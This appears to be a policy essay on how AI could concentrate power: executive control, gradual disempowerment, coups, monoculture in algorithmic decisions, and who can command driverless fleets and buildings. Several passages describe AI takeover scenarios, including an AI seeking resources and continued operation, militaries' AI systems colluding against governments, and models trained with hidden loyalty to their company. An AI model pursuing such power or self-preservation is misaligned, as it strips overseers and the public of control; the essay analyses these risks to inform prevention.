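- **Secrecy.** Military AI that nobody can explain, inside programmes that nobody outside may see, would be very hard for Congress to oversee.

Control of machines would matter most for enforcement. In Rozenshtein's example, immigration officers still carry out the software's millions of directives. A president who could also command cars and door locks would need fewer officers and could pressure people without arresting them.

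Rozenshtein argues that all this is possible with current tools or will be within a few years, and that it fits existing constitutional doctrine. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, the federal government's inventory of April 2026 listed 3,611 uses of AI, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilot. Agencies put 445 of them in a "high-impact" category, for tools that can influence decisions about people's legal position or material circumstances. Such wide use still falls short of central control, because hundreds of separate tools in separate agencies would be hard to steer from one office.

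A reply on the legal website Lawfare argues that the greater change will come from information flowing up to a single model that advises the president, rather than from copies of the president's views flowing down. If so, whoever trains the model has a large say in what the president knows, and the president could become as dependent on engineers as the dictators whom Gunitsky and Schneier describe.

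The lecture is more convincing on how a president could control the executive branch than on how this would end in dictatorship. A president with perfectly obedient departments still has to leave after losing an election, and in the United States the states and counties run the elections. To stay, the president would have to use enforcement and propaganda to tilt the vote, which would be a form of democratic backsliding with more effective tools. Rozenshtein admits that the available remedies are weak. Congress could pass a bill giving itself a say before agencies deploy powerful systems, but the president can veto it, and a human who must approve each decision may approve them all. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) states the claim more cautiously, offering as a starting hypothesis that AI is likely to strengthen the executive at the expense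 of the other branches unless policy counteracts it.

### A slow loss of influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that could unfold without a coup or anyone planning it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they can't function without people. People influence these systems by voting and choosing what to buy, but also, less visibly and perhaps more importantly, by being needed to run them. As AI takes over more of the work, people lose this last source of influence, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

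The process could start with labour. About 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep human staff lose business to competitors, and the money that would have paid wages goes to the owners of the machines or to businesses that AI systems run. Young people and employers may stop investing in skills as soon as they expect machines to acquire them. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The years just before the collapse might therefore feel prosperous, and few voters would see a reason to stop the automation.

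A government funded by income tax benefits when its citizens are healthy, educated and productive, and it relies on most of them to pay without being forced. "Rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. Tax on the profits of AI companies could have the same effect as oil, because people who once funded the state would instead receive money from it.

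If policing were automated, a government would no longer risk officers refusing its orders. It would also no longer need to treat well the families its police and soldiers come from. Better surveillance could let a state break up protests before they grow, so the threat of revolt, which has restrained even autocrats, would be weaker.

Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, and an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and summarise, and they are trained on one another's output, so an idea could eventually spread without benefiting any human. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and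 a few lines of prompting could then make Meta's Llama 3.1 behave like Sydney. The harm was slight, but the behaviour had passed from one company's model to another's without anyone intending it.

Each loss makes the others more likely. When people lose their wages, they ask the state for support, and the state gains leverage over them just as it stops needing their taxes. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on lobbying and persuading the public to support more automation. If voters ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, they give it more control over what they read. And a government with automated police can ignore the protests of people who have lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, meaning that a remedy for one failing system relies more on another that is weakening for the same reason.

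The argument may go too far. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. So explicit rights can outlast a government's economic need for its citizens, at least where those rights are already well established. Lionel Page also describes a more hopeful scenario, in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. That would strengthen the visible forms of citizens' control over government while the less visible ones decline. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and no country has yet tried to sustain a democracy without such workers.

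The result could be milder than a dictatorship in the usual sense. People would still vote and might be well off, but AI systems would draft and interpret the laws and advise the politicians. The population would then have little leverage against anyone who later attempted a coup.

### An AI system in charge

Davidson and colleagues point out that the fear of an AI takeover closely resembles the fear of an AI-enabled coup. In both cases, people build superhuman AI and the AI seizes power. In a takeover it seizes power for itself, because its goals differ from those its makers intended, while in a coup it does so for the small group that controls it. Davidson and colleagues consider the two risks similarly important but think researchers have neglected coups much more.

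Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain that an AI may seek resources and continued operation, even without hating anyone, because these can help it achieve many different goals. They add that not every capable system must behave this way. A takeover would require an AI with this tendency, developers who missed it, and access to important systems. An operator who had already connected a city's cars, locks, robots and cameras to the AI would have given it that access.

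National armies could give AI control of machines on a larger scale. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects every military to come to depend on AI for defence against other countries' AI. If the systems that run the American and Chinese forces both had goals of their own, they might cooperate to take power from both governments, even if their goals differed.

According to a note in *New 80k problem profile*, some researchers doubt that human and machine takeovers are worth separating. They argue that most scenarios involve both, so it will be unclear at the time who is in charge, and that most of the future's value is lost either way. People in the imaginary city might indeed be unable to tell whether the mayor or the system had closed their street. The distinction still matters for prevention, because research that makes AI more obedient reduces the risk of a machine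 takeover but also makes AI soldiers more reliable for a would-be dictator.

### What the 23% means

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post by the forum user nonplus for the research group Forethought, estimates the probability of each of several routes. It puts the overall chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. For a reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the estimate contributes about 12 percentage points of risk, plus any risk that arises if alignment fails.

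Routes involving a head of government account for most of the 23%. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of a company add up to about 8%, within the range Kastner's team gave.

The 23% figure doesn't cover everything described above. It assumes that alignment has been solved, which excludes an AI system taking power for itself. It includes a slow loss of influence only if a handful of people end up in power. A dictator who used robots to seize one medium-sized country and held it for fifty years wouldn't count. The 23% also isn't an update of Caplan's 5%, which covered only totalitarian rule of the whole world.

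The estimates have wide ranges. They combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a forecast into parts lets critics see exactly which part to dispute, but it also makes the result look firmer than it is. Suppose a hypothetical route has five steps, each with a 75% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. The whole route then has a 24% chance of success. At 65% per step the total falls to 12%, and at 85% it rises to 44%, yet hardly anyone can tell 65% from 85% by intuition for events that have never happened.

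Weather forecasters can learn from thousands of past forecasts, but nobody has a similar record for predicting the end of democracy. So the 23% is mainly evidence that someone who has thought about the matter in detail doesn't regard the danger as remote. The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the total, because a mistake about how capable AI will become would raise or lower the estimates for all the routes together and affect their ranking less.

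### Could a government stop a company?

Companies score lower because they have to get past their own governments. A government can see a company becoming too powerful, nonplus argues, and has the means to stop it. A small example is the export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026.

Cotra gives reasons to doubt that this would always work. The leading AI companies are now within a few months of each other, but a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI does most of the research. As an illustration, if the capability of the best models doubles every year, a three-month lead makes a company's models about 1.2 times as capable as its rivals'. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes them eight times as capable. At some point, no other AI or human institution might be able to defend against the leader's system. The police and the army would then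 need protection from the leading company, but could only buy it from that company.

Cotra sees two ways the company could use this position. The AI it sells to the government could be secretly or openly loyal to the company, which would be like having double agents run the state. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. The second plan undermines the assumption that the government can see what is going on, because officials may not know what an unreleased model can do.

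To prevent this, Cotra suggests requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would check that they complied. Keeping several companies level with each other would also help, but a closer race leaves each less time for safety work.

One of Cotra's readers, who comments as Linch, thinks it much more likely that governments will partly or fully nationalise AI companies and decide what the models are loyal to. This fits nonplus's ranking, in which an alliance between a head of government and a company is among the largest risks. Linch and Cotra disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve. Gradual improvement gives officials time to notice a company's growing power and take control of the company, but if AI improves very fast and in private, they may find out too late.

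### The case that AI spreads slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether AI will spread as fast as many of these scenarios assume. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from making the changes that organisations need to use them. The organisational changes take time. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also warn against confining powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, since that would itself concentrate power.

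Their argument is mainly about adoption, so the rapid improvement of AI models since then doesn't refute it. Even some who take superintelligence seriously allow for a slow outcome. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "not much" as one possible result of building AI with general human-level abilities. In that scenario, bottlenecks slow further progress, competitors catch up, and governments cope.

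Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow institutions to hold AI back, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to outpace those institutions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, while people and parliaments carried on at their usual pace. If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

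Which of them is right may depend on the route. Gradual disempowerment requires most employers and government offices to change how they work, so slow adoption would delay it greatly. A coup needs only one army to adopt the technology, and Cotra's scenario needs only one company. Control of a city's machines falls in between. Landlords replace locks and lifts every few decades, so the hardware will spread slowly. But once it is in place, an over-the-air update can put it under new command overnight, without the rebuilding that delayed electric factories.

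Sienicki and Sienicki raise a different objection, which applies however fast AI spreads. They argue that concentrated power isn't enough to show that a catastrophe or a permanent loss of human influence will follow. In their view, anyone who predicts either outcome has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail, and evidence for one step doesn't count as evidence for the rest. They also don't assume that spreading power widely makes it safe, since powerful systems in many hands may be harder to monitor.

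This is a fair demand, and some scenarios meet it better than others. Davidson and colleagues explain why people refusing to take part might no longer stop a coup. Kulveit and colleagues explain why strikes and taxes might lose their force, but are less persuasive on why voters wouldn't act while they still could. The imaginary city example doesn't explain why the council couldn't replace the operator. If the council can cancel the contract and have another firm take over the cars and locks within a week, the operator has a great deal of power but can still lose it.

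## Why one controller could narrow a society's diversity

Even if the company that runs the imaginary city has no political ambitions, it has to decide when the heating comes on, how late the lifts run and whether a car will wait while someone loads a drum kit. Dozens of landlords and taxi firms would make these decisions in different ways, whereas a single controller sets one policy for everyone, plus any exceptions it chooses to allow. The arguments for expecting people to live more alike under such a system are much older than AI.

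### Mill, Hayek and Scott

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody knows in advance which ways of living are best, and that people differ too much for one way to suit them all. He thought a society therefore needs "experiments of living", in which some people try something odd, others see how it turns out, and the good ideas spread. Mill also imagined something close to a single controller. If the roads, railways, banks and insurance offices were all branches of the government, he wrote, the country would be free only in name, even with a free press and an elected legislature. He thought the harm would be greater the more efficiently the machinery worked.

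If this is right, experiments in the imaginary city will dwindle without anyone banning them. Suppose a group wants to run an all-night kitchen for shift workers. It needs a building that stays warm and unlocked at 3 a.m., and cars that will stop outside. If the operator's rules don't allow for this, the group can't go to a more lenient landlord. But shared rules can also make experiments easier. Drivers in a country all keep to the same side of the road, and this has done little to make them live alike. Mill's worry applies more to rules about who may use something, and for what, than to technical standards.

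Friedrich Hayek's essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) argues that a central planner lacks much of the knowledge an economy runs on. This knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. It is scattered among individuals, and most of it is lost when officials turn it into statistics. Prices let people act on what they know without having to report it to anyone.

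A controller with sensors in every building has far more information than a planner had in 1945. It can detect that a flat is empty, but not that the tenant's mother will be back from hospital in an hour and needs the place warm. Somebody would have to tell it, and it would need a way to act on the request. A controller could also use prices, for example by charging more for cars at busy times, so Hayek's argument against central planning doesn't automatically count against single control. The argument does suggest that people with unusual habits would fare worst, because the controller has few similar cases to learn from.

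The political scientist James C. Scott described in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) how governments simplify places to administer them. His opening example is German scientific forestry. Foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, because the timber was easier to measure and manage. The first crop grew very well, but later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile.

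By analogy, the operator would press for a city that its machines can read. It might ask the council to remove market stalls that confuse the cars, or phase out the metal keys that neighbours lend each other. Each change would look sensible, and informal arrangements might be lost without any record. Scott didn't think that simplification always ends badly. The disasters he studied also involved great faith in planning, a state willing to use force and a public too weak to resist. A city whose residents can still vote out the council has some protection. Scott added that large companies also simplify when it is profitable.

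### Ten gatekeepers or one

A *monoculture* here means that the same system, or close copies of it, makes many decisions, so those decisions share its errors and tastes. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants.

Suppose ten gatekeepers, such as landlords and pharmacists, each wrongly refuse 10% of the people who come to them, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten refuse the same person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so in a city of a million this will almost certainly happen to nobody. About 65% of people will be refused at least once, but they can go elsewhere. Now suppose all ten use one shared system with the same error rate. All ten refuse the same 100,000 people, and the other 900,000 are never wrongly refused. The average rate of wrongful refusal is still 10%, so the operator can truthfully report that its error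 rate is no worse than before, and most voters will have no experience of the problem.

Real gatekeepers' decisions partly overlap, because they share prejudices and sources of information. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap among employers that used the same vendor. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Its models differ from job to job, but they reuse the same game results for up to 330 days. Among people who applied for ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. On average, a model recommended rejecting 41.8% of applicants, so if the ten decisions were independent, only about one person in 6,000 would fail all of them. This calculation is rough because rejection rates vary between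 jobs, but Bommasani and colleagues' own test, which allows for that variation, also found more blanket rejections than chance would produce.

They then examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the number of blanket rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets cover different kinds of jobs and stages of hiring, so the vendor may not explain the whole gap. In the hiring data, a little variety among models also helped applicants a great deal. When Bommasani and colleagues had 495 of the vendor's models score a sample of 939 applicants, even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52 of them. If a city used one model for every decision about access, a person it rejected would have no other model to turn to.

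Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that this kind of reasoning proves less than it seems to. If 90 firms each have one job and there are 100 candidates, ten people will end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A firm whose first choice has taken another job moves down its list, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. The gatekeeper example works only because each gatekeeper applies a fixed pass mark and can admit any number of people.

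This objection is strong for hiring, but most of a city controller's decisions are more like the gatekeeper example. A lock doesn't have to let in a fixed number of people, and a pharmacy that turns one customer away doesn't have to serve another instead. The objection applies better to things in short supply, such as flats or cars at rush hour.

### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

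The gatekeeper example assumes that the shared system is as inaccurate as the people it replaces. A more accurate system would shut out fewer people, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it still isn't always better for everyone to use it.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They hire in a random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate according to its ranking. A firm can use its own staff, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The result depends on two conditions:

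- **A first choice is worth having.** Take two independent rankings of equal accuracy, π and σ, which disagree about who is best. On average, the first candidate in π must still be better than the second. In symbols, E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0, where π₁ and π₂ are the values of the candidates whom π places first and second.
- **A weak rival is good for you.** The firm that hires second must do better, on average, when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

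If both conditions hold, then for any level of staff accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose regardless of what the other does. Yet both firms would do better if they both relied on their staff.

In a small example of how this can happen, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to a firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the models Kleinberg and Raghavan use. In it, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. The factor is 0.5 for staff and 0.46 for the algorithm, so staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Each firm's hire has the following expected value.

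| This firm uses | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 6.18, but would have got 6.21 if neither had adopted it. When the algorithm underrates the best candidate, it does so for both firms, whereas a second opinion might have caught the mistake. Both firms miss the best candidate 12.7% of the time when they share the algorithm and 11.6% when they use their own staff.

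The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and the trap exists only while the algorithm puts the best candidate first between roughly 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If it is any better than that, both firms gain from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with a loss of about 4%, and they show that sharing an algorithm does no harm under another standard model of ranking. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the damage in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

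So the theorem is a weak reason to fear a single controller that is much more accurate than the people it replaces. But the reassuring results also depend on firms being free to stop using the shared algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a firm can profit by finding good people whom the algorithm overlooks, which keeps the damage small. A shopkeeper in the imaginary city lacks that freedom because the controller operates her door, so she can't act on her own judgement about a customer.

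### Giving up too soon

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it explores too little, which is close to a mathematical version of Mill's argument. They use a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, in which people choose one after another between two options with unknown chances of success. Each person picks whichever option has done better so far. If the better option has bad luck early on, people stop choosing it, and nobody learns that it was better.

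In a monoculture everyone sees the same record, so early bad luck with the better option misleads them all. If people belong to separate groups that keep their own records, some groups will probably stay with the better option. For example, if each group has a 20% chance of wrongly giving up on it, the chance that five independent groups all do so is only 0.03%. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough time, separate groups are more likely to produce the evidence that identifies the better option. In the city, the options might be two ways of running a care home or sharing out street space.

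A single system can overcome this problem if it experiments on purpose, as online platforms already do when they show some users a result that looks second best. It could also combine many methods. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of hiring, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate estimates chose better people than the firms did on their own. They doubt that this is always practical, because someone still has to produce the separate estimates. Mill proposed something similar for government. He wanted information to be gathered at the centre and shared widely, but power to be spread out as much as possible.

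Planned experiments also differ from Mill's in who chooses them. An operator can test two heating schedules and keep the one that brings fewer complaints. It is less likely to test a way of living that it has never thought of or that looks like a failure by its own measure. The all-night kitchen might well fail by that measure, because it uses a lot of heat to serve a few people.

### Values that stop changing

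Societies have usually been able to correct such mistakes later, because rulers die and their successors think differently. *Lock-in* means that values or rulers can no longer be changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AI with general human-level abilities would make extreme forms of lock-in technically feasible. Such AI could preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values without error, and institutions built on it could competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift as each generation reinterprets what the founders wanted, but a digital system can keep many copies of its instructions, compare them and repair any that have changed.

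The argument is about whether lock-in would be possible, not whether anyone will do it. A lasting lock-in also needs an institution that can defend itself against every rival, which the operator of one city can't do. The values don't have to be narrow, since someone could lock in a constitution that protects minorities. But the founders would still be deciding for later generations which kinds of diversity to protect, and they might leave out some that nobody had yet imagined.

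The loss depends on how many people's values shape the outcome. Suppose one person in 10,000 both sees a serious moral mistake of their time and would use power to correct it. A group of 25 randomly chosen rulers has only a 0.25% chance of including such a person, while a group of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Real ruling groups would probably do worse, because close colleagues think more alike than strangers, and a lone dictator may hear only from flatterers. A larger group also has more chances to strike bargains in which people with different values jointly support things they all care about a little.

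Diversity also has drawbacks. People with very different values find it harder to agree and are more likely to fight. As more people hold great power, the chance grows that one of them will use it to destroy everything. Suppose one person in a million would do so. The chance of including such a person is about 1% with 10,000 power-holders, but 63% with a million. On these made-up rates, the chance of having a reformer and no destroyer is about 94% with 50,000 power-holders and only 37% with a million. The exact numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern suggests that most of the benefit of diversity comes well before everyone has the power to do anything they like. By the same reasoning, rule by a handful of people gives up nearly all of that benefit.

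### Sameness in what AI writes

Researchers have more direct evidence on a narrower question than what one system might do to a society, namely whether existing AI models give varied answers when many would be acceptable. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted the answers into embeddings, as Yang and Roberts did with words, and measured the similarity between answers, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models from the Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

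The similarity between models matters more for the case against a single controller. If rival companies' systems give much the same answers, splitting control of a city among them would restore less variety than one would expect from the number of companies.

Jiang and colleagues' results look less dramatic after a reanalysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Two answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic, length and style. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. A score of 0.8 is therefore less extreme than it looks beside the average of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests. Some of the effect remains, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceed 0.8 two to three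 times as often as same-request pairs with different ideas.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same request to 15 newer models, and about 80% of the answers compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and nobody has yet collected a matching set of human answers, so it is impossible to know whether the models are less varied than the people they learned from. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for something that avoided clichés or that other models wouldn't say, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, although the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise.

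*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study, compares people working with and without AI. It reports that people's metaphors became more alike as a group when AI supplied the ideas. Linguistically diverse groups produced more varied metaphors, but with AI assistance they kept this advantage only if people still generated the ideas themselves. So the effect may depend more on which part of the work people hand over to AI than on whether they use it.

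### Does the sameness feed on itself?

Models learn from what people write, and people learn from models. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, examine whether this loop could fix a whole population in a false belief. In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate some quantity. Each person makes observations, tells the AI what they believe and hears back a summary of everyone's beliefs. The trouble is that people treat the summary as independent evidence when it already contains their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. If

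(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the group becomes ever more confident and never settles on the truth. With 100 people and one AI, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. In larger groups people may trust each other's reported opinions less, so the condition won't automatically hold for a whole country.

Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that knew only what they believed. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people were told how much to trust the authority, so the result shows that this feedback loop can make opinions converge but is weak evidence of how real people behave.

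Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence from real use. They analysed conversations that some 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through a public website over about a year. Concepts related to morality, politics or religion became less varied over time in conversations with GPT-4, but more varied in conversations with GPT-3.5. Diversity also turned downward when the site switched to newer versions of the models. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of diversity trended downward after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage, which seems right, because something else could have changed at the same time.

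### From text to machines

These findings apply only partly to a system that runs machines. A chatbot could answer a request for a metaphor in thousands of ways, but it still tends to produce the river metaphor. A building's heating comes on at six because somebody set it to six. Sameness in the imaginary city would come mainly from such settings and rules, so it could arise even if the underlying AI were extremely inventive. Chatbot users can also ignore an answer or ask again, but residents couldn't get past a locked door that way.

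The research on text is more relevant where a language model exercises judgement, such as when it decides whether the all-night kitchen is a proper use of the building. Language models already make similar judgements in scientific peer review. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI-written reviews are changing the criteria that reviewers apply to papers, including papers written without AI.

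There is less evidence on AI systems that act. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies language models that act for shippers in a freight market where prices, capacities and ratings respond to their actions. On the first day the models agreed to an extreme degree. Whether this lasted depended on the market's institutions rather than on the mix of models. That is fairly encouraging for a city with several operators, because crowding and higher prices can lead them to make different choices. A single controller would set many of the prices and ratings itself, so this pressure to vary might disappear.

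### What one controller could do for minorities

Gatekeepers who decide independently also differ in their prejudices. If one taxi driver in five refuses to pick up a Black passenger, the drivers' independence doesn't help that passenger. A single operator could require every car to stop for everyone and check whether they did. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes the decisions. Hiring data partly support this. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% of the positions they could test put Black applicants at a legally significant disadvantage, although the vendor's overall figures looked acceptable. They could find this because one company held all the records, but they also needed that company to agree to share them.

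A controller could also adapt its services to each person. Some buildings already have lifts that stop at every floor on the Sabbath, so that observant Jews can ride without pressing a button. Software could offer this in every building in the city, along with earlier heating during Ramadan and doors that stay open longer for wheelchair users. Small landlords may not know or care about such needs, so one capable system could support more ways of living than a hundred such owners do.

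To personalise its services, the controller must know who is Jewish, Muslim or disabled, or at least who asks for what. A later operator could use the same list to exclude people. Qiu and colleagues also argue that fitting a model to each user only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Personalisation doesn't make people independent either, since a tenant who gets the settings she asked for still depends on the operator's willingness to keep providing them.

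### The case for watching everyone

The most serious argument on the other side comes from Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), where it leads him to consider worldwide surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons happened to need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom argues that if people could have made them in a kitchen, civilisation as we know it could hardly have survived.

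The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably stop people from preparing a terrible act, the world can't reliably solve its collective problems, and people have a wide range of motives. This diversity of motives can be dangerous because even if only one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide.

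Making everyone's motives safe would be very hard, so Bostrom looks mainly to much stronger policing and global governance. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI screens the recordings for signs of forbidden activity. He accepts that this would risk turnkey totalitarianism. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident it is false.

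If he is right, a society might have to give up some freedom to keep any diversity at all, because people killed in a catastrophe can't try out different ways of living. But preventing a catastrophe requires control over only a short list of acts. A state could watch closely for home-made pathogens and still let hundreds of landlords set their own heating. For dangers that depend on unusual equipment, monitoring laboratories and suppliers may be enough. The case for a single controller is stronger if anyone could do the damage at home within hours, because the authorities would then need to see into every home and might need to lock doors or stop cars at once.

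## Who can command cars, robots and buildings today

Nobody can yet stop a city's cars and lock its doors with one command. Even with a single driverless car or robot, several people can usually change what it does, each by a different method. These methods can affect anywhere from one machine to millions.

### Layers of command

| Layer | Who can usually change it | What one change reaches |
|---|---|---|
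| Trained model | The developer, with a lot of data and computing power | Every machine that installs the new version |
| Standing instructions | Staff with permission to edit them | Every conversation or task from then on |
| Over-the-air update | Whoever holds the maker's signing key | A whole fleet, or any chosen part of it |
| Dispatch | The operator's software and control room | All the cars or robots in a service area |
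| Remote assistance | One trained employee | Usually one machine at a time |
| Login credentials | The account holder, or anyone with the password | Whatever the account covers, from one car to a chain of shops |
| Off-switch | A bystander, the operator or the authorities | One machine from its own button, a fleet from the control room |

The trained model is the network of numbers that turns camera images into steering, or a question into an answer. Retraining it is slow and expensive, but a change reaches many machines. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, told investors in October 2025 that customers' cars and the company's robotaxis run mostly the same algorithms, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. A fault or hidden loyalty introduced in training could therefore reach both.

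Standing instructions are text that a language model receives before the user's first message, and someone with access can edit them in minutes. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to these instructions.

Instructions can also limit what a model does. In December 2025 the researcher Jane Manchun Wong found more than 1,200 lines of instructions for an unreleased assistant in the app of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. The assistant, based on Google's Gemini model, could adjust the cabin's temperature and lighting, but it had to keep its identity separate from the software that drives the car. A passenger who tricked such an assistant could change the cabin's temperature but not the car's route. Waymo could remove that separation, though it would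 have to change the car's software as well as the instructions.

A carmaker can send an over-the-air update to its whole fleet or only to selected cars. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the warnings in its driver-assistance system, and sent the fix over the air. When Hurricane Irma approached Florida in 2017, the company temporarily unlocked extra battery capacity in certain cars so that their owners could drive farther. A carmaker could presumably use the same method to shorten the range of selected cars.

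A car accepts a software update only if it has a valid digital signature, which the maker produces with a secret key. Without that key, even a police force that owns its cars can't install its own driving software on them. Makers often send an update to a few cars first, mainly to catch mistakes. This also gives engineers and owners a little time to notice a malicious change, unless the change takes effect only later.

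Two companies can run a fleet together. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber's app assigns riders to Waymo's cars, and Waymo's software drives them. People still help cars that get into difficulty. In early 2026, Waymo told the US Senate that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for some 3,000 cars, and that some of them worked in the Philippines. Waymo says the assistants respond to requests from the car's software, which still does the driving. Assistants might notice if a fleet were being misused, but those who see only the cars that request help would probably miss one that had been deliberately delayed.

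Login credentials may be the easiest way to join systems from different companies. eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* describes an AI agent that signs into apps and websites as a person would, even when they have no dedicated interface for software. Several of these bots can work in parallel and exchange context. A landlord who gave one the password to a building's control panel would connect a language model to the heating and locks without an engineer's help. If thousands of landlords did this, the same AI would operate all their buildings, although each landlord could still change the password.

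The effect of an off-switch depends on where the model runs. A Tesla drives itself with a computer inside the car, so shutting down the company's data centres would not stop it. Musk told investors that Grok is far too big to fit in a car, and that Tesla's humanoid robot uses it to recognise and generate speech. Without Grok, the robot might still walk but not understand a spoken order to stop, which is a good reason to give it a physical stop button. Stopping a whole fleet from the control room can also be dangerous, because the cars may block the road.

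### The Musk companies

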